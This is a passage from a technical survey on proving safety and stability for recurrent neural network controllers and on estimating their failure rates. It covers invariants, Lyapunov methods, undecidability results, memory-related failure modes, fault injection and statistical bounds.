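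All the benchmarks use feedforward controllers rather than recurrent ones, and in the general setup these receive only the current plant state. VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, comes closest to having memory. Every second it gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". The previous advisory determines which of nine networks computes the next one, so the loop has a memory with nine possible values. CORA does not support several controllers in discrete time, so its team wrote a separate algorithm for this benchmark.

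VerticalCAS also shows how much a verdict depends on the assumed disturbances. For most advisories, the pilot may choose among three accelerations. With an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA verified safety for ten steps if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest together. At −19.5 feet per second, both cases were safe. These results do not settle the original question of whether the system is safe for every possible choice. Three choices at each of ten steps give up to 59,049 sequences, and the worst sequence may not consist of the worst choice at each step.

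## Proving safety for unlimited time, and where proof is impossible

A power grid or a chemical plant may run for years, so a proof of safety over T steps leaves most of its operation uncovered. However large T is, the proof does not establish safety after step T. For example, suppose the one-unit loop in setting A starts at its unstable resting state (x ≈ 4.62, h ≈ 0.92), but with x raised by a millionth. The excess grows by about 17% per step, so x stays below 5 for about 80 steps and then diverges. A proof that x stays below 5 for 50 steps would be correct but would miss this divergence. A smaller excess delays the divergence, so no fixed T is long enough to reveal it for every start.

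### Invariant sets and barrier functions

Proofs for unlimited time use induction. The engineer looks for a set I of joint states (x, h) with three properties:

- I contains every starting state.
- From any state in I, every possible disturbance leads to another state in I.
- I contains no unsafe state.

The loop then starts in I and never leaves it, so it is safe forever. Computer scientists call such a set an inductive invariant. The proof covers only one step of the loop, but it must cover that step from every state in I, including states the loop never visits.

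The states within the safety limit rarely form such a set. Suppose |x| must stay below 0.5 in setting C. From x = 0.4 and memory h = −1, the next x is 1.36. The loop would never reach that combination of x and h, but only a set that restricts h as well as x can exclude it.

Separate limits on x and h are not enough here. The boxes in the last section stopped growing only at |x| ≈ 9.86, and no smaller box is invariant except the single point zero. The Lyapunov function that proved setting C stable, V = x² − 1.4·x·h + 3.5·h², falls at every step, so a loop that starts in the ellipse V ≤ 0.01 never leaves it. This ellipse contains every start with |x| ≤ 0.1 and an empty memory, and |x| never exceeds 0.108 inside it. Safety from these starts is therefore proved for unlimited time, rather than for the 11 steps that the boxes could cover.

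A barrier function puts the same argument into a formula. It is a function B of the joint state that is at most zero at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never goes from zero or below to a positive value in one step. In the example, B = V − 0.01 works because V is at least 0.215 wherever |x| ≥ 0.5.

Disturbances enlarge the set. Suppose a disturbance pushes the plant by up to 0.01 at every step. Without the push, √V shrinks by at least 7.5% per step, and the push adds at most 0.01 to it. The loop therefore never leaves the set √V ≤ 0.134. In this set |x| is at most 0.145, so it stays within the limit of 0.5 even if the pushes never stop and always come in the worst direction.

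A bounded proof can be combined with an unlimited one. Suppose setting C starts with |x| ≤ 5 and an empty memory, and |x| must stay within 5.2. The set V ≤ 25 contains every starting state, but it also contains states with |x| as large as 5.39, so it does not prove that the limit holds. After one step, V is at most 21.4, and |x| is at most 4.99 everywhere in that smaller set. The starting states are within the limit, and the smaller set covers every later step.

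A proof for a bounded time also holds for unlimited time if the last reachable set lies inside the first, because the loop then repeats a case that the proof already covers. With a recurrent controller, this condition often fails simply because the first set contains only states with an empty memory, while later sets include states where the memory has filled. The engineer then has to widen the first set to include the memory contents that arise in operation.

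### Guessing a bound for each memory unit

An ellipse is easy to find for two variables, but a network with many units needs an automatic search. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) guess a bound on each memory unit as a function of time, check it with a verifier for feedforward networks, and correct it if the check fails.

Their introductory example has one memory unit, m⁺ = max(0, m + v), with inputs v between −3 and 3 and an empty memory at the start. The question is whether the output, which equals the new m, can reach 16 within five steps. The guess is that at step t the stored value is at most 3·(t − 1). Two checks follow:

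1. If m ≤ 3·(t − 1) and v ≤ 3, is the new value at most 3·t? It is, so the guess is an invariant.
2. If m ≤ 3·(t − 1), v ≤ 3 and t ≤ 5, can the output reach 16? It cannot, because 12 + 3 = 15.

Both checks concern a single step. Jacoby and colleagues turn the memory units into ordinary inputs, limited by the guessed bounds, and add the time t as one more input. The resulting feedforward network is only one neuron larger than the original, however many steps the verification covers, whereas unrolling would have copied the network once per step.

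The guesses have the form α·(t − 1), and a binary search finds α. If the first check fails, the bound is too low and the search raises α. If the first check passes and the second fails, the bound is too loose and the search lowers α.

When units feed each other, their bounds depend on each other. In another example from Jacoby and colleagues, one unit adds a second unit's memory and an input of up to 3 to its own memory. A bound of 8·(t − 1) on the first unit is provable if the second unit stays at zero, but it doesn't. Raising the second unit's bound to 2·(t − 1) makes the first bound unprovable, because at the fourth step the sum can reach 24 + 6 + 3 = 33 and the first bound allows only 32. They therefore use a mixed-integer solver to find all the bounds of a layer together, as tight as possible.

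In 2020, their tool took 2.5 seconds on a small speaker-recognition network over 180 time steps, while the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues had not finished after 24 hours. They also tried six larger networks of about 220 neurons, with 2 to 8 memory units in each recurrent layer. In 2,850 queries, they tested whether small changes to a voice sample could make the runner-up speaker win after 2 to 20 steps. The tool proved robustness in 67% of the queries, with a median time of 5.4 seconds, and left the other 33% undecided.

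The tool proved fewer cases as the number of steps grew, because its bounds can become too loose over time. For example, suppose a unit forgets half its memory at each step and updates as m⁺ = max(0, 0.5·m + v), with v at most 1. The memory never exceeds 2, but the tightest provable bound of the form α·(t − 1) has α = 1, which allows 20 at step 21. A constant bound of 2 is better here, because if m ≤ 2, the new value is at most 0.5·2 + 1 = 2. This bound also holds for unlimited time, whereas the study only considered finite numbers of steps. The study's voice samples also did not depend on the network's output. In a control loop, the output affects the plant, which determines the range of later inputs, so the proof has to bound the plant and the memory together.

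Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, take up the closed loop. For a fixed number of steps, they carry the set of possible memory contents from one step to the next, which needs fewer variables than rebuilding the network for every step. For unlimited time, they present what they describe as the first sound algorithm for loops with recurrent controllers. To prove that the plant always stays in a set C, the algorithm

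1. assumes that every measurement so far came from a plant state in C,
2. computes all the actions that the controller could then take, whatever its history, and
3. checks that none of these actions can move the plant out of C in one step.

If the check succeeds, the plant stays in C forever. The environment may be non-deterministic, so the proof can cover disturbances.

The drawback is that step 3 combines every plant state with every possible action. In setting C, with |x| ≤ 0.5, the memory can reach 0.19 under the worst history. The check then combines x = 0.5 with an action that pushes x further up by 0.19, and 0.45 + 0.19 exceeds 0.5. The smallest limit that passes is 9.86, the same as for the boxes. Hosseini and Lomuscio's networks use ReLU instead of tanh, but the drawback would be the same. Their paper is a short abstract without experiments, so it does not show how often the check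 succeeds on trained controllers.

### Lyapunov functions over plant and memory

A Lyapunov function proves both that the loop is safe and that it returns to its target. For a recurrent controller, the function has to depend on h as well as x. In setting C, for example, the state x = 0, h = 0.5 leads to x = −0.5. A function of x alone that is smallest at the target would rise in this step, so it cannot be a Lyapunov function for the loop.

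Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, searches for such functions by semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation whose constraints are LMIs. The plant's equations have to be polynomials, and the network's activation functions need an exact description by polynomial equations and inequalities. For y = max(0, z) this description is

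y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y·(y − z) = 0

The last condition forces y to be either 0 or z, and the other two select the larger. The search is for a polynomial V that satisfies

V ≥ 0  and  V⁺ − V ≤ −‖x‖²

wherever the network's description holds. V may depend on the outputs of the neurons too, which allows it to have different formulas in different regions of the state space.

These two inequalities guarantee that x converges to zero, because adding up the second one over a whole run shows that the sum of all the ‖x‖² never exceeds the starting value of V. To find V, the solver searches for a way to write V − V⁺ − ‖x‖² as a sum of squares plus terms that the network's description makes nonnegative. A sum of squares is never negative, and deciding whether a polynomial is one reduces to an LMI on its coefficients.

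An exact description of a ReLU network can prove stability where sector bounds cannot. A ReLU network passes a signed number x through a layer as the difference of two units, y₁ = max(0, x) and y₂ = max(0, −x). Suppose the loop is x⁺ = 0.9·(y₁ − y₂), which equals 0.9·x. The sector bounds on the two units also permit y₁ = x and y₂ = −x at the same time. In that case the state would grow by a factor of 1.8 at each step, so those bounds alone cannot prove stability. The exact description excludes this case because one of the two outputs would be negative. The two equations for y₁ and y₂, together with y₁·y₂ ≥ 0, imply that (y₁ − y₂)² ≤ x², so the Lyapunov function V = 6·x² proves stability.

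Korda tested the method on randomly generated stable loops with linear plants and ReLU controllers. With one hidden layer, the solver took the following times:

| Plant states | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 s | 1.2 s | 3.9 s | 59 s |
| 20 | 0.9 s | 11 s | 32 s | set-up over 2 h |
| 30 | 1.4 s | 15 s | 59 s | set-up over 2 h |
| 50 | 46 s | set-up over 2 h | set-up over 2 h | set-up over 2 h |

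In the cases marked "set-up", the modelling software needed more than two hours to prepare the problem, a delay that a faster implementation might avoid. A network with 30 layers, 20 neurons per layer and 10 states took 16 seconds. The method certified every stable loop, a result the theory does not explain. The sample was favourable, though, because every plant was stable without control and none of the weights came from training.

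These controllers have no memory, but a recurrent ReLU controller fits the same scheme if its memory h joins x in the state and h⁺ becomes an additional output of the network. A plant with 10 states and a controller with 20 memory entries would then form a problem the same size as the 30-state cases. A tanh network would need to be approximated first.

Korda also proves that a polynomial Lyapunov function exists on any bounded region if the network's output changes at most in proportion to changes in its input and a twice differentiable Lyapunov function with suitable quadratic bounds exists. This partly justifies the search, but the proof gives no limit on the polynomial's degree that an engineer could compute from the weights.

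### Why no algorithm can decide stability in general

That gap can't be closed. A question about a class of systems is undecidable if no algorithm stops on every member of the class with the correct answer. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable* (2001), prove this for loops of the form

x⁺ = sat(A·x)

where A is a matrix of rational numbers and sat clips every entry to the range from −1 to 1. This is a plain recurrent network without inputs or offsets, with a clipped line in place of tanh. No algorithm can decide for every A whether all runs converge to zero.

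The proof makes the network imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The argument has five steps.

1. Store the tape in the digits of two numbers, one for each side of the reading head. In base 4, with the digit 0 for the symbol 0 and the digit 2 for the symbol 1, the tape 1, 0, 1 becomes 2/4 + 0/16 + 2/64 = 0.53125.
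2. Read and write by arithmetic. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the first digit, 2, leaves 0.125, which encodes the remaining tape 0, 1. Numbers that begin with 0 lie between 0 and 0.25, and those that begin with 2 lie between 0.5 and 0.75. The gap lets a continuous function treat the two cases differently, so a few layers of clipped sums can carry out any step of the machine.
3. Add a guard variable. It stays at 1 as long as the machine keeps running, and once it falls to zero, it pulls all the other variables to zero.
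4. Spread the layers over the blocks of one large matrix A, so that several steps of the network carry out one step of the machine.
5. Apply a theorem by Hooper, that no algorithm can decide whether a given Turing machine halts from every possible configuration. The network converges to zero from every start exactly if the machine halts from every configuration, so an algorithm for stability would contradict Hooper's theorem.

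The question remains undecidable even if A is nilpotent, meaning that without clipping every run would reach zero after finitely many steps. It is decidable if A is symmetric, in which case its eigenvalues determine the answer.

Korda transfers the result to control loops with the identity

sat(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1) − 1

by which a small ReLU network reproduces the clipping. Stability is therefore undecidable for linear plants with ReLU controllers. It follows that no formula can tell an engineer in advance how high a polynomial degree Korda's own method needs.

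Linear predictive control, which is common in industry, has the same limitation. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, gives a construction that takes only a few lines. The plant is x⁺ = 2·A·x + u, and the controller looks one step ahead, minimises ‖u‖² + ‖x⁺‖² and keeps every entry of x⁺ between −1 and 1. Write v for A·x. The action that leads to x⁺ is u = x⁺ − 2v, so the cost is

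‖x⁺ − 2v‖² + ‖x⁺‖² = 2·‖x⁺ − v‖² + 2·‖v‖²

The permitted x⁺ that minimizes the objective is the point closest to v within the limits, which is sat(A·x), so the loop reproduces the undecidable system exactly. This result does not depend on longer horizons, multiple optimal actions, or states from which the controller has no permitted action. A second construction needs only three plant states and six control inputs, though the number of constraints grows with the size of the Turing machine it encodes.

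### How the difficulty grows with the number of steps

Safety questions have a similar limit. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a ReLU network N with at most four neurons per layer that feeds its output back as its next input, x⁺ = N(x). The question is whether any start in a given region leads to a given target region, such as the unsafe states, within T steps. The difficulty depends on how the question states T:

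| Time limit | Difficulty | Finding a violation |
|---|---|---|
| T in unary (1,000 as a thousand marks) | NP-complete | a proposed start is quick to check by simulation |
| T in binary (1,000 as ten digits) | NEXP-complete | the simulation itself can take exponentially long |
| none | undecidable | if no violation exists, the simulation never ends |

"Quick" and "exponentially long" are relative to the length of the question. A T with 40 binary digits can be about a trillion, so a short question can cover a very long run. Nobody knows a method that is quick for all cases of an NP-complete problem, and mathematicians have proved that no such method exists for NEXP-complete problems.

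The construction again stores a tape in digits, this time 1 and 3 in base 4. But practical verifiers check whole boxes of starting states, and most numbers in a box contain other digits. The network can't convert them to valid codes first, because any continuous function that maps a box into the valid codes is constant. Bournez and colleagues therefore use one of the four variables as a flag, which rises when the network reads an invalid digit and never falls again. The target region requires the flag to be zero, so an invalid starting state can never count as a violation.

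These networks are only four neurons wide, though they can have many layers. A narrow controller can therefore still be hard to verify.

### Does undecidable mean uncertifiable?

An engineer may be able to certify a recurrent controller for unlimited operation even without an algorithm that works for all such controllers. The engineer needs a proof for only one loop and can change the controller if the search for a proof fails.

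Blondel and colleagues also show that a computer can find a stability proof for every stable saturated linear system. The procedure first checks that the matrix A is stable without clipping. It then computes the set of all possible states after one step, two steps and so on, and stops when that set lies strictly within the limits. From then on nothing clips, and the loop is an ordinary stable linear system. For the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), the largest possible first entry of the state is 1 after each of the first three steps and 0.75 after the fourth, so the proof is complete after four steps. For an unstable system, the procedure may run forever. Because stability is undecidable, there is no computable limit on the waiting time, so an engineer who has waited a week doesn't know whether to wait longer.

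Undecidability is also a worst-case result, and the worst cases are networks built to imitate a Turing machine. Korda's random loops were all certifiable, and Korda suggests that average-case analysis would suit the problem better. Experiments are needed to show whether trained recurrent controllers resemble the random loops or the networks that imitate Turing machines. Bournez and colleagues say their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks.

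The constructions also rely on exact arithmetic. Each shift of the tape multiplies a number by 4, and any error in the number grows by the same factor. A standard 64-bit floating-point number stores about 26 base-4 digits, so after about 26 shifts a rounding error is as large as the number. Sensor noise in a physical plant would make the tape unreadable much sooner.

In *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, Blanc and Bournez (2023) call a system robust if arbitrarily small perturbations do not change which states it can reach, and they prove that reachability is decidable for robust systems. The method runs two searches side by side, one of which must stop if the system is robust. The first simulates the system and stops if it reaches the target. The second divides the state space into ever finer cells and stops once it finds a precision at which even the perturbed system cannot reach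 the target.

Setting A is a fragile case. If the loop starts exactly at its resting state near x = 4.62, x never exceeds 5, but the slightest push in the wrong direction makes x exceed 5. The exact answer to the safety question is therefore "safe", but no engineer would want a certificate based on it.

Decidable questions can still take too much computation to answer. Blanc and Bournez show that polynomial memory is enough if the necessary precision grows only polynomially, but the time may still be exponential. A plant with 2 state variables and a controller with 20 memory entries, each resolved to 10 bits, together have about 10⁶⁶ cells. Bounded questions also remain hard when the verifier is allowed some error. Bournez and colleagues consider a version in which the verifier must answer yes if some run comes within δ of the target, must answer no if all runs stay more than 2δ away, and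 may give either answer in between. This version is NP-complete even with T in unary and networks with six neurons per layer, and the result covers tanh and most other common activation functions.

Designers can also avoid the hard cases by restricting the controller, as the recurrent equilibrium network does. The Turing machine constructions have to magnify small differences, but a contracting system shrinks them. Bournez and colleagues expect reachability to be easier for networks that never expand differences, but they leave this open. The whole control loop has to contract, and a contracting controller does not ensure that. If the loop contracts at a known rate towards a known safe resting state, safety only has to be proved for a limited, computable number of steps, because after that every run is close enough to the resting state to stay safe.

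Undecidability rules out a tool that gives a correct verdict on every loop. Löfberg concludes that a general method must sometimes return no answer, rely on conditions that some stable loops fail, or run forever on some inputs. If such a tool reaches no verdict on a controller, the engineer still doesn't know whether the loop is stable. Retraining the controller in a form that is easier to prove stable may then be quicker than searching longer for a proof.

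## How models with memory fail, and how failure rates are estimated

A stability or safety proof covers only the loop its equations describe. In operation, the memory can hold contents that the proof ruled out, a run can last longer than any in training, and a hardware fault can change a stored number. An engineer whose proof has such gaps, or who has no proof, needs to know how models with memory fail and how often.

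In setting A of the one-unit loop, the same sensor reading can precede recovery or failure, depending on the controller's memory. Suppose the plant is at x = 4.5 and the sensor reads 4.5. If the memory is h = 0.9, the next state is 5.4 − 0.9 = 4.5, so the deviation does not grow, and the loop then returns to its target. If the memory is h = −0.9, the next state is 5.4 + 0.9 = 6.3, which is beyond 5, where no control action can bring the plant back. The memory corrects itself to 0.59 one step later, but that is too late. A controller that forgets quickly can therefore still fail if the plant passes the point of recovery before the memory corrects itself. At x = 4.5 the loop recovers only if the memory is above about 0.8, so it also fails when the memory is empty.

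### Wrong memory at the start or after a switch

A network that takes over a moving plant, after a restart or from another controller, has no washout period and must act before its memory has adjusted to the plant's state. In setting A, the loop diverges if the network takes over at x = 3.9 with an empty memory. If the network first reads the measurements while another controller holds the plant at 3.9, its memory rises to about 0.89 within a few steps and the takeover succeeds.

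*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) documents the effect in an LSTM that controls a robot hand. In each of 10,000 simulated trials, the hand had to flip a cube 50 times. Early flips failed most often, and the first took 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the LSTM's memory mid-trial, the next flip took longer again, but hardly any trials failed, probably because the cube was already well positioned in the hand. More trials failed when they kept the memory but changed the physics, such as the friction, so outdated memory did more harm here than no memory.

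The researchers also disabled a random joint mid-trial. The network adapted, but it never performed quite as well as it did in trials where the joint was disabled from the start. The researchers suggest that its memory had "locked-in" some information about the intact hand. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the network had ten more flips in the other trials to learn about the disabled joint.

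Losing memory can be worse than never having had any. Zhao, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *DRAM*, added a recurrent memory to a robot manipulation policy and tested it on long simulated tasks, with 300 runs per setting:

| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| kept for the whole task | 99.0% |
| emptied every 256 frames | 91.3% |
| emptied every 8, 32 or 128 frames | about 73–76% |
| policy without the memory module | 96.0% |

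The policy had learned to rely on its memory. Training also emptied the memory only between tasks, so the policy had probably never encountered an empty memory in the middle of a task. The drop in performance can be temporary, however. In *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025), recurrent controllers for simulated walking robots received zeros in place of their memory for the first 100 steps. They performed poorly during those steps and then recovered fully.

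### Runs longer than those in training

A network can also fail because its memory gradually moves to values that never occurred in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu studied this in language models, including Mamba, in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025). Models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) often predicted much worse beyond that length. In one model, the spread of the memory values almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192. A repaired version of that model had larger values at almost every position and still worked well, so large values alone were not the problem.

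The fix was to start training runs from the final memory of a different text instead of from zero. About 500 extra training steps, 0.1% of the original training budget, let models trained on 2,000-token texts handle texts of 128,000 tokens. This procedure seems promising for controllers because it would also prepare a network to take over mid-run. But the paper has no experiments on control tasks, and in a control loop the memory values that occur also depend on the plant.

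The failure can come suddenly. In *Diagnosing and Preventing Instabilities in Recurrent Video Processing*, Tanay, Sootla and colleagues (2020) ran a recurrent video-denoising network on four sequences of 1,600 frames. Such networks typically train on at most ten frames at a time. In all four sequences, the picture quality was steady for between 200 and 1,500 frames, then collapsed and never recovered. The residual controllers of Barbara and colleagues behaved similarly in closed-loop control, looking stable for 100 seconds and diverging later.

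### Saturation that outlasts its cause

Control engineers call this failure windup when it occurs in a proportional-integral controller. While the actuator is at its limit, the error persists and the controller's running sum of the error keeps growing. When the error finally changes sign, the controller keeps pushing the wrong way until the sum has come down.

An LSTM cell can do the same. With a forget gate of 0.99, the state c of the cell described in the first section climbs towards 100 under a lasting input. The output depends on tanh(c), which stays above 0.995 until c has fallen to 3, about 350 steps after the input vanishes. Even if the network writes −1, the strongest opposite value, at every step, c takes 69 steps to change sign. At a hundred updates per second, the controller would push the wrong way for 0.7 seconds.

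The collapsed video network is a documented example of values that stay at their limits, though it comes from image processing. Tanay and colleagues add that squashing an unstable network's output formally bounds it but does not make the network stable, because the output then saturates. The bounded state of a tanh network or GRU is therefore little evidence that the network still works.

In *Loss-of-Control Prediction of a Quadcopter Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Altena, van Beers and de Visser (2023) made quadcopters lose control in 172 flights, mostly by commanding a spin of 2,000 degrees per second. Saturation of the rotor commands was the clearest early sign of the loss of control. However, ordinary flight-control software flew the quadcopters and the recurrent networks only predicted the loss, so the flights provide no evidence that a neural controller's memory prolongs saturation.

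### Accumulating error in learned plant models

A learned plant model that feeds its predictions back into itself accumulates errors, and after a few steps it may receive inputs unlike any in its training data. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects control. Their planner uses a latent world model, a learned plant model that works on a compressed code of camera images. The model's state holds the current code and its recent changes. On a simulated two-joint arm, the planner reached the goal in 83.5% of 200 runs with a model trained to predict several steps ahead, but in only 24.5% with a model trained on single steps.

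*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that a policy with a fixed error rate per step succeeds less often on longer tasks, because errors have more chances to occur. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a fatal error, the success rate is 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Feedback can correct many errors, so the true decline is often slower.

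### Corrupted memory and fault injection

Cosmic radiation and electrical disturbances can flip a bit in a computer. Such faults are rare, so engineers introduce them deliberately, which is called fault injection. They specify a fault model (such as one flipped bit, or a bit stuck at 0), a location (such as a weight or an intermediate result) and a time. They then sort the runs by outcome. The fault may have no visible effect, produce a detectable error such as an infinite value, or change the result without any warning, which is called silent data corruption and is usually the most dangerous outcome.

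In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) flipped bits in three image classifiers. In one of them, ResNet-50, flipping a sign or exponent bit in a weight silently changed 1.8% of the answers. Almost all of these errors came from flipping the highest exponent bit, which turns a small number into an enormous one.

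This suggests a simple remedy called range restriction. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) record the largest value each layer produces on training data and cut off anything beyond it during operation. The share of injected faults that silently corrupted the result fell from 14.92% to 0.44% in classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% in networks that steer a car, with about 0.5% more computation. In one example, a fault changed the steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and range restriction brought it back to 156.91°.

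These results do not carry over directly to networks with memory, which Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude. Geissler and colleagues inject a new fault into the intermediate results for every image, because the next image overwrites them. But the next input does not fully overwrite a hidden state, so a fault there can persist. Error-correcting memory chips do not solve this, because they store whatever value the processor computes for h⁺, even if a fault made it wrong.

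A small fault injection on setting A shows the difference. Computers commonly store h as 32 bits: a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Suppose one of these bits flips when x = 4.5 and h = 0.9. In the last column, range restriction keeps h between −1 and 1, the range of tanh.

| Flipped bit | h becomes | Loop | Loop with range restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign | −0.9 | diverges | diverges |
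| highest exponent bit | about 3·10³⁸ | diverges | recovers |
| one of the next six exponent bits | between 0 and 0.23 | diverges | diverges |
| lowest exponent bit | 1.8 | recovers | recovers |
| one of the top two fraction bits | 0.65 or 0.78 | diverges | diverges |
| one of the other 21 fraction bits | 0.88 to 0.96 | recovers | recovers |

Ten of the 32 possible bit flips destroy the loop, and range restriction prevents only one of these failures, because the other nine flips leave h at a value that would be normal in another situation. Timing matters just as much. At x = 1.2 and h = 0.4, only flipping the highest exponent bit destroys the loop, and range restriction prevents that failure. A tester who injected faults only near the target would therefore conclude that range restriction solves the problem.

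*SpikeFI* (2024) is a fault injection tool for spiking networks, whose neurons carry an internal state and communicate by pulses. It lets the user set when a fault starts and ends. According to its description, the original behaviour should return once the fault ends. In a network with memory, this happens only if the state also recovers, and in a control loop, the plant must recover too. In one example, the fault is a flip from 0.9 to −0.9 that lasts one step, but the plant never recovers.

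Other campaigns vary the type of fault or the hardware. *Fault Injection in Native Logic-in-Memory Computation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2023) found that stuck bits reduce accuracy more than flipped bits in networks with binary weights. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) applies electromagnetic pulses to a commercial neural network chip, again with convolutional networks. According to the paper, earlier work on this chip had not examined whether a fault persists beyond the calculation in which it occurs, which is the main question for a controller with memory.

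Evidence on recurrent controllers in closed loops is thin, and none of these campaigns connects a network with memory to a plant. The nearest substitute is *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, in which Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed the hidden states of trained networks while the networks solved mazes and played simple video games. The networks settled into repeating cycles and soon returned to them after a disturbance. Across trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, small deviations mostly shrank over 1,000 steps, whereas in untrained networks they grew.

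That result is encouraging, but the growth rates describe only tiny deviations, and a flipped bit can cause a huge one. In setting A, small deviations near the target also shrink, by about 8% per step, yet the flip at x = 4.5 is still fatal. The games also restart at the end of each episode, so loss of control in them is never permanent.

### How many runs a failure rate takes

Suppose a controller completes n independent missions without a failure. If its true failure probability per mission is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives

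p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, the failure probability is therefore at most about 3/n. Showing that it is below 10⁻³ takes about 3,000 missions without a failure. If one mission fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. If the engineer then repairs the controller, the count starts again, because the earlier missions tested a different controller.

Typical robot experiments are far too small to support strong claims. Zhao and colleagues report 100% success in 20 real insertion trials with their memory module, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

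For very small failure rates, the rule requires more missions than anyone can run. Showing that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁹ takes three billion missions without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation if each mission lasts an hour. Demonstrating even the looser limit that Chen and colleagues cite from the car safety standard ISO 26262, ten failures per billion hours, would take about 34,000 failure-free years. A simulator can run missions much faster, but the result applies only to the simulator. Nobody can check that a simulator is accurate enough to be right about the one mission in a billion that fails.

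Fault injection partly solves this problem, because it separates how often a fault occurs from how often it causes a failure. Suppose bit flips strike the controller's memory once per million hours, and 3,000 runs with injected flips produce no failure. Each flip then has at most a 10⁻³ chance of causing a failure, so flips cause at most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. This calculation requires a reliable estimate of how often flips occur, and the injected flips must occur in realistic proportions, including at moments like x = 4.5. It covers only failures caused by bit flips.

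### Why the unit of trial is a mission

For a memoryless classifier, each image can count as an independent trial. The steps of a controller with memory are not independent, because each step starts from the state left by the previous one. Suppose 1% of missions begin with a memory state that leads to divergence. A single million-step mission that begins in any other state provides almost no evidence about that 1%, because it samples only one starting state.

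Each trial also has to last as long as the mission. *LongForcing* (2026), a paper on world models that generate long videos, puts this in a formula. Let τ be the first step at which a run goes wrong. Tests of length H₁ then underestimate the failure probability of missions of length H₂ by exactly

P(H₁ < τ ≤ H₂)

In the video study by Tanay and colleagues, this term accounted for the entire failure probability. All four sequences failed within 1,600 frames, but tests of fewer than 200 frames would have detected none of the failures.

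A targeted search can find failures faster than random missions. Tanay and colleagues used gradient ascent to look for 81-frame inputs that make the output diverge. The same networks were stable under this search and in runs on two and a half hours of video. But failures found this way do not give a failure rate, because the search does not sample inputs as often as they occur in operation.

### Random scenarios for an LSTM

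The 3/n rule counts violations of a limit fixed in advance. The scenario method works out the limit from the runs. In their 2019 LSTM study, Bonassi and colleagues applied it to their model of a pH neutralisation plant:

1. Draw N random starting memories and input sequences, each 2,000 steps long.
2. Run the network on each and record the largest output.
3. Take the largest of these N values, ρ, as the limit.

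With confidence 1 − β, a new random run exceeds ρ with probability at most ε, provided that

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + 1)

For ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives 2,964 runs. The resulting limits were close to those of the simulated plant, so the network does not produce physically implausible outputs for these inputs.

The formula gives more runs than necessary. Let q be the value that a new run exceeds with probability ε. The limit ρ is too low only if all N runs stayed below q, which has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. For the same ε and β, 1,375 runs are therefore enough. The 3/n rule rests on the same reasoning, so the 2,964 runs also show, with 95% confidence, that a new run exceeds ρ with probability at most 0.1%.

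The network satisfies the ISS condition, so its outputs are bounded and a finite limit exists. But the probability statement comes from the random draws, and it holds only for inputs drawn in the same way. In this study the inputs were steps of random height that lasted between 300 and 2,000 seconds. A predictive controller would choose inputs by optimising over the network's predictions, and those inputs might almost never occur among such random steps.

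Sampling the closed loop instead of the network solves this problem. Each scenario consists of a starting state for the plant and the memory, a disturbance, and a sequence of sensor noise, from which the simulation computes the network's inputs. These scenarios are independent, so the formula applies. The result is valid only for the controller tested, not for a retrained version.

### Conformal bounds for a latent world model

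Nath and colleagues' predictive controller requires a bound on its world model's error, and they obtain a probabilistic one by conformal prediction. They set aside n transitions that the model did not train on and score each one by its prediction error, scaled by the error that a second network predicts for it. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)·(1 − δ), rounded up. A new transition's score is at most this value with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of the errors.

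For a plan of T steps, the method allows a probability of δ/T that the error exceeds its bound at each step. The chance that any step exceeds its bound is then at most δ, even if the errors at different steps depend on each other. The controller computes which states it could reach with errors up to the bound and keeps them away from anything that a learned checker classifies as unsafe. The probability of at least 1 − δ that all errors stay within their bounds does not account for the checker's own error rate.

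Dividing by T means the method needs many more transitions. The bound is infinite if the position in the sorted list exceeds n, so a finite bound requires at least T/δ − 1 transitions. For δ = 5%, that is 799 transitions for a plan of 40 steps and about 200,000 for a plan of 10,000 steps. For δ = 10⁻⁹, even the 40-step plan requires about 40 billion.

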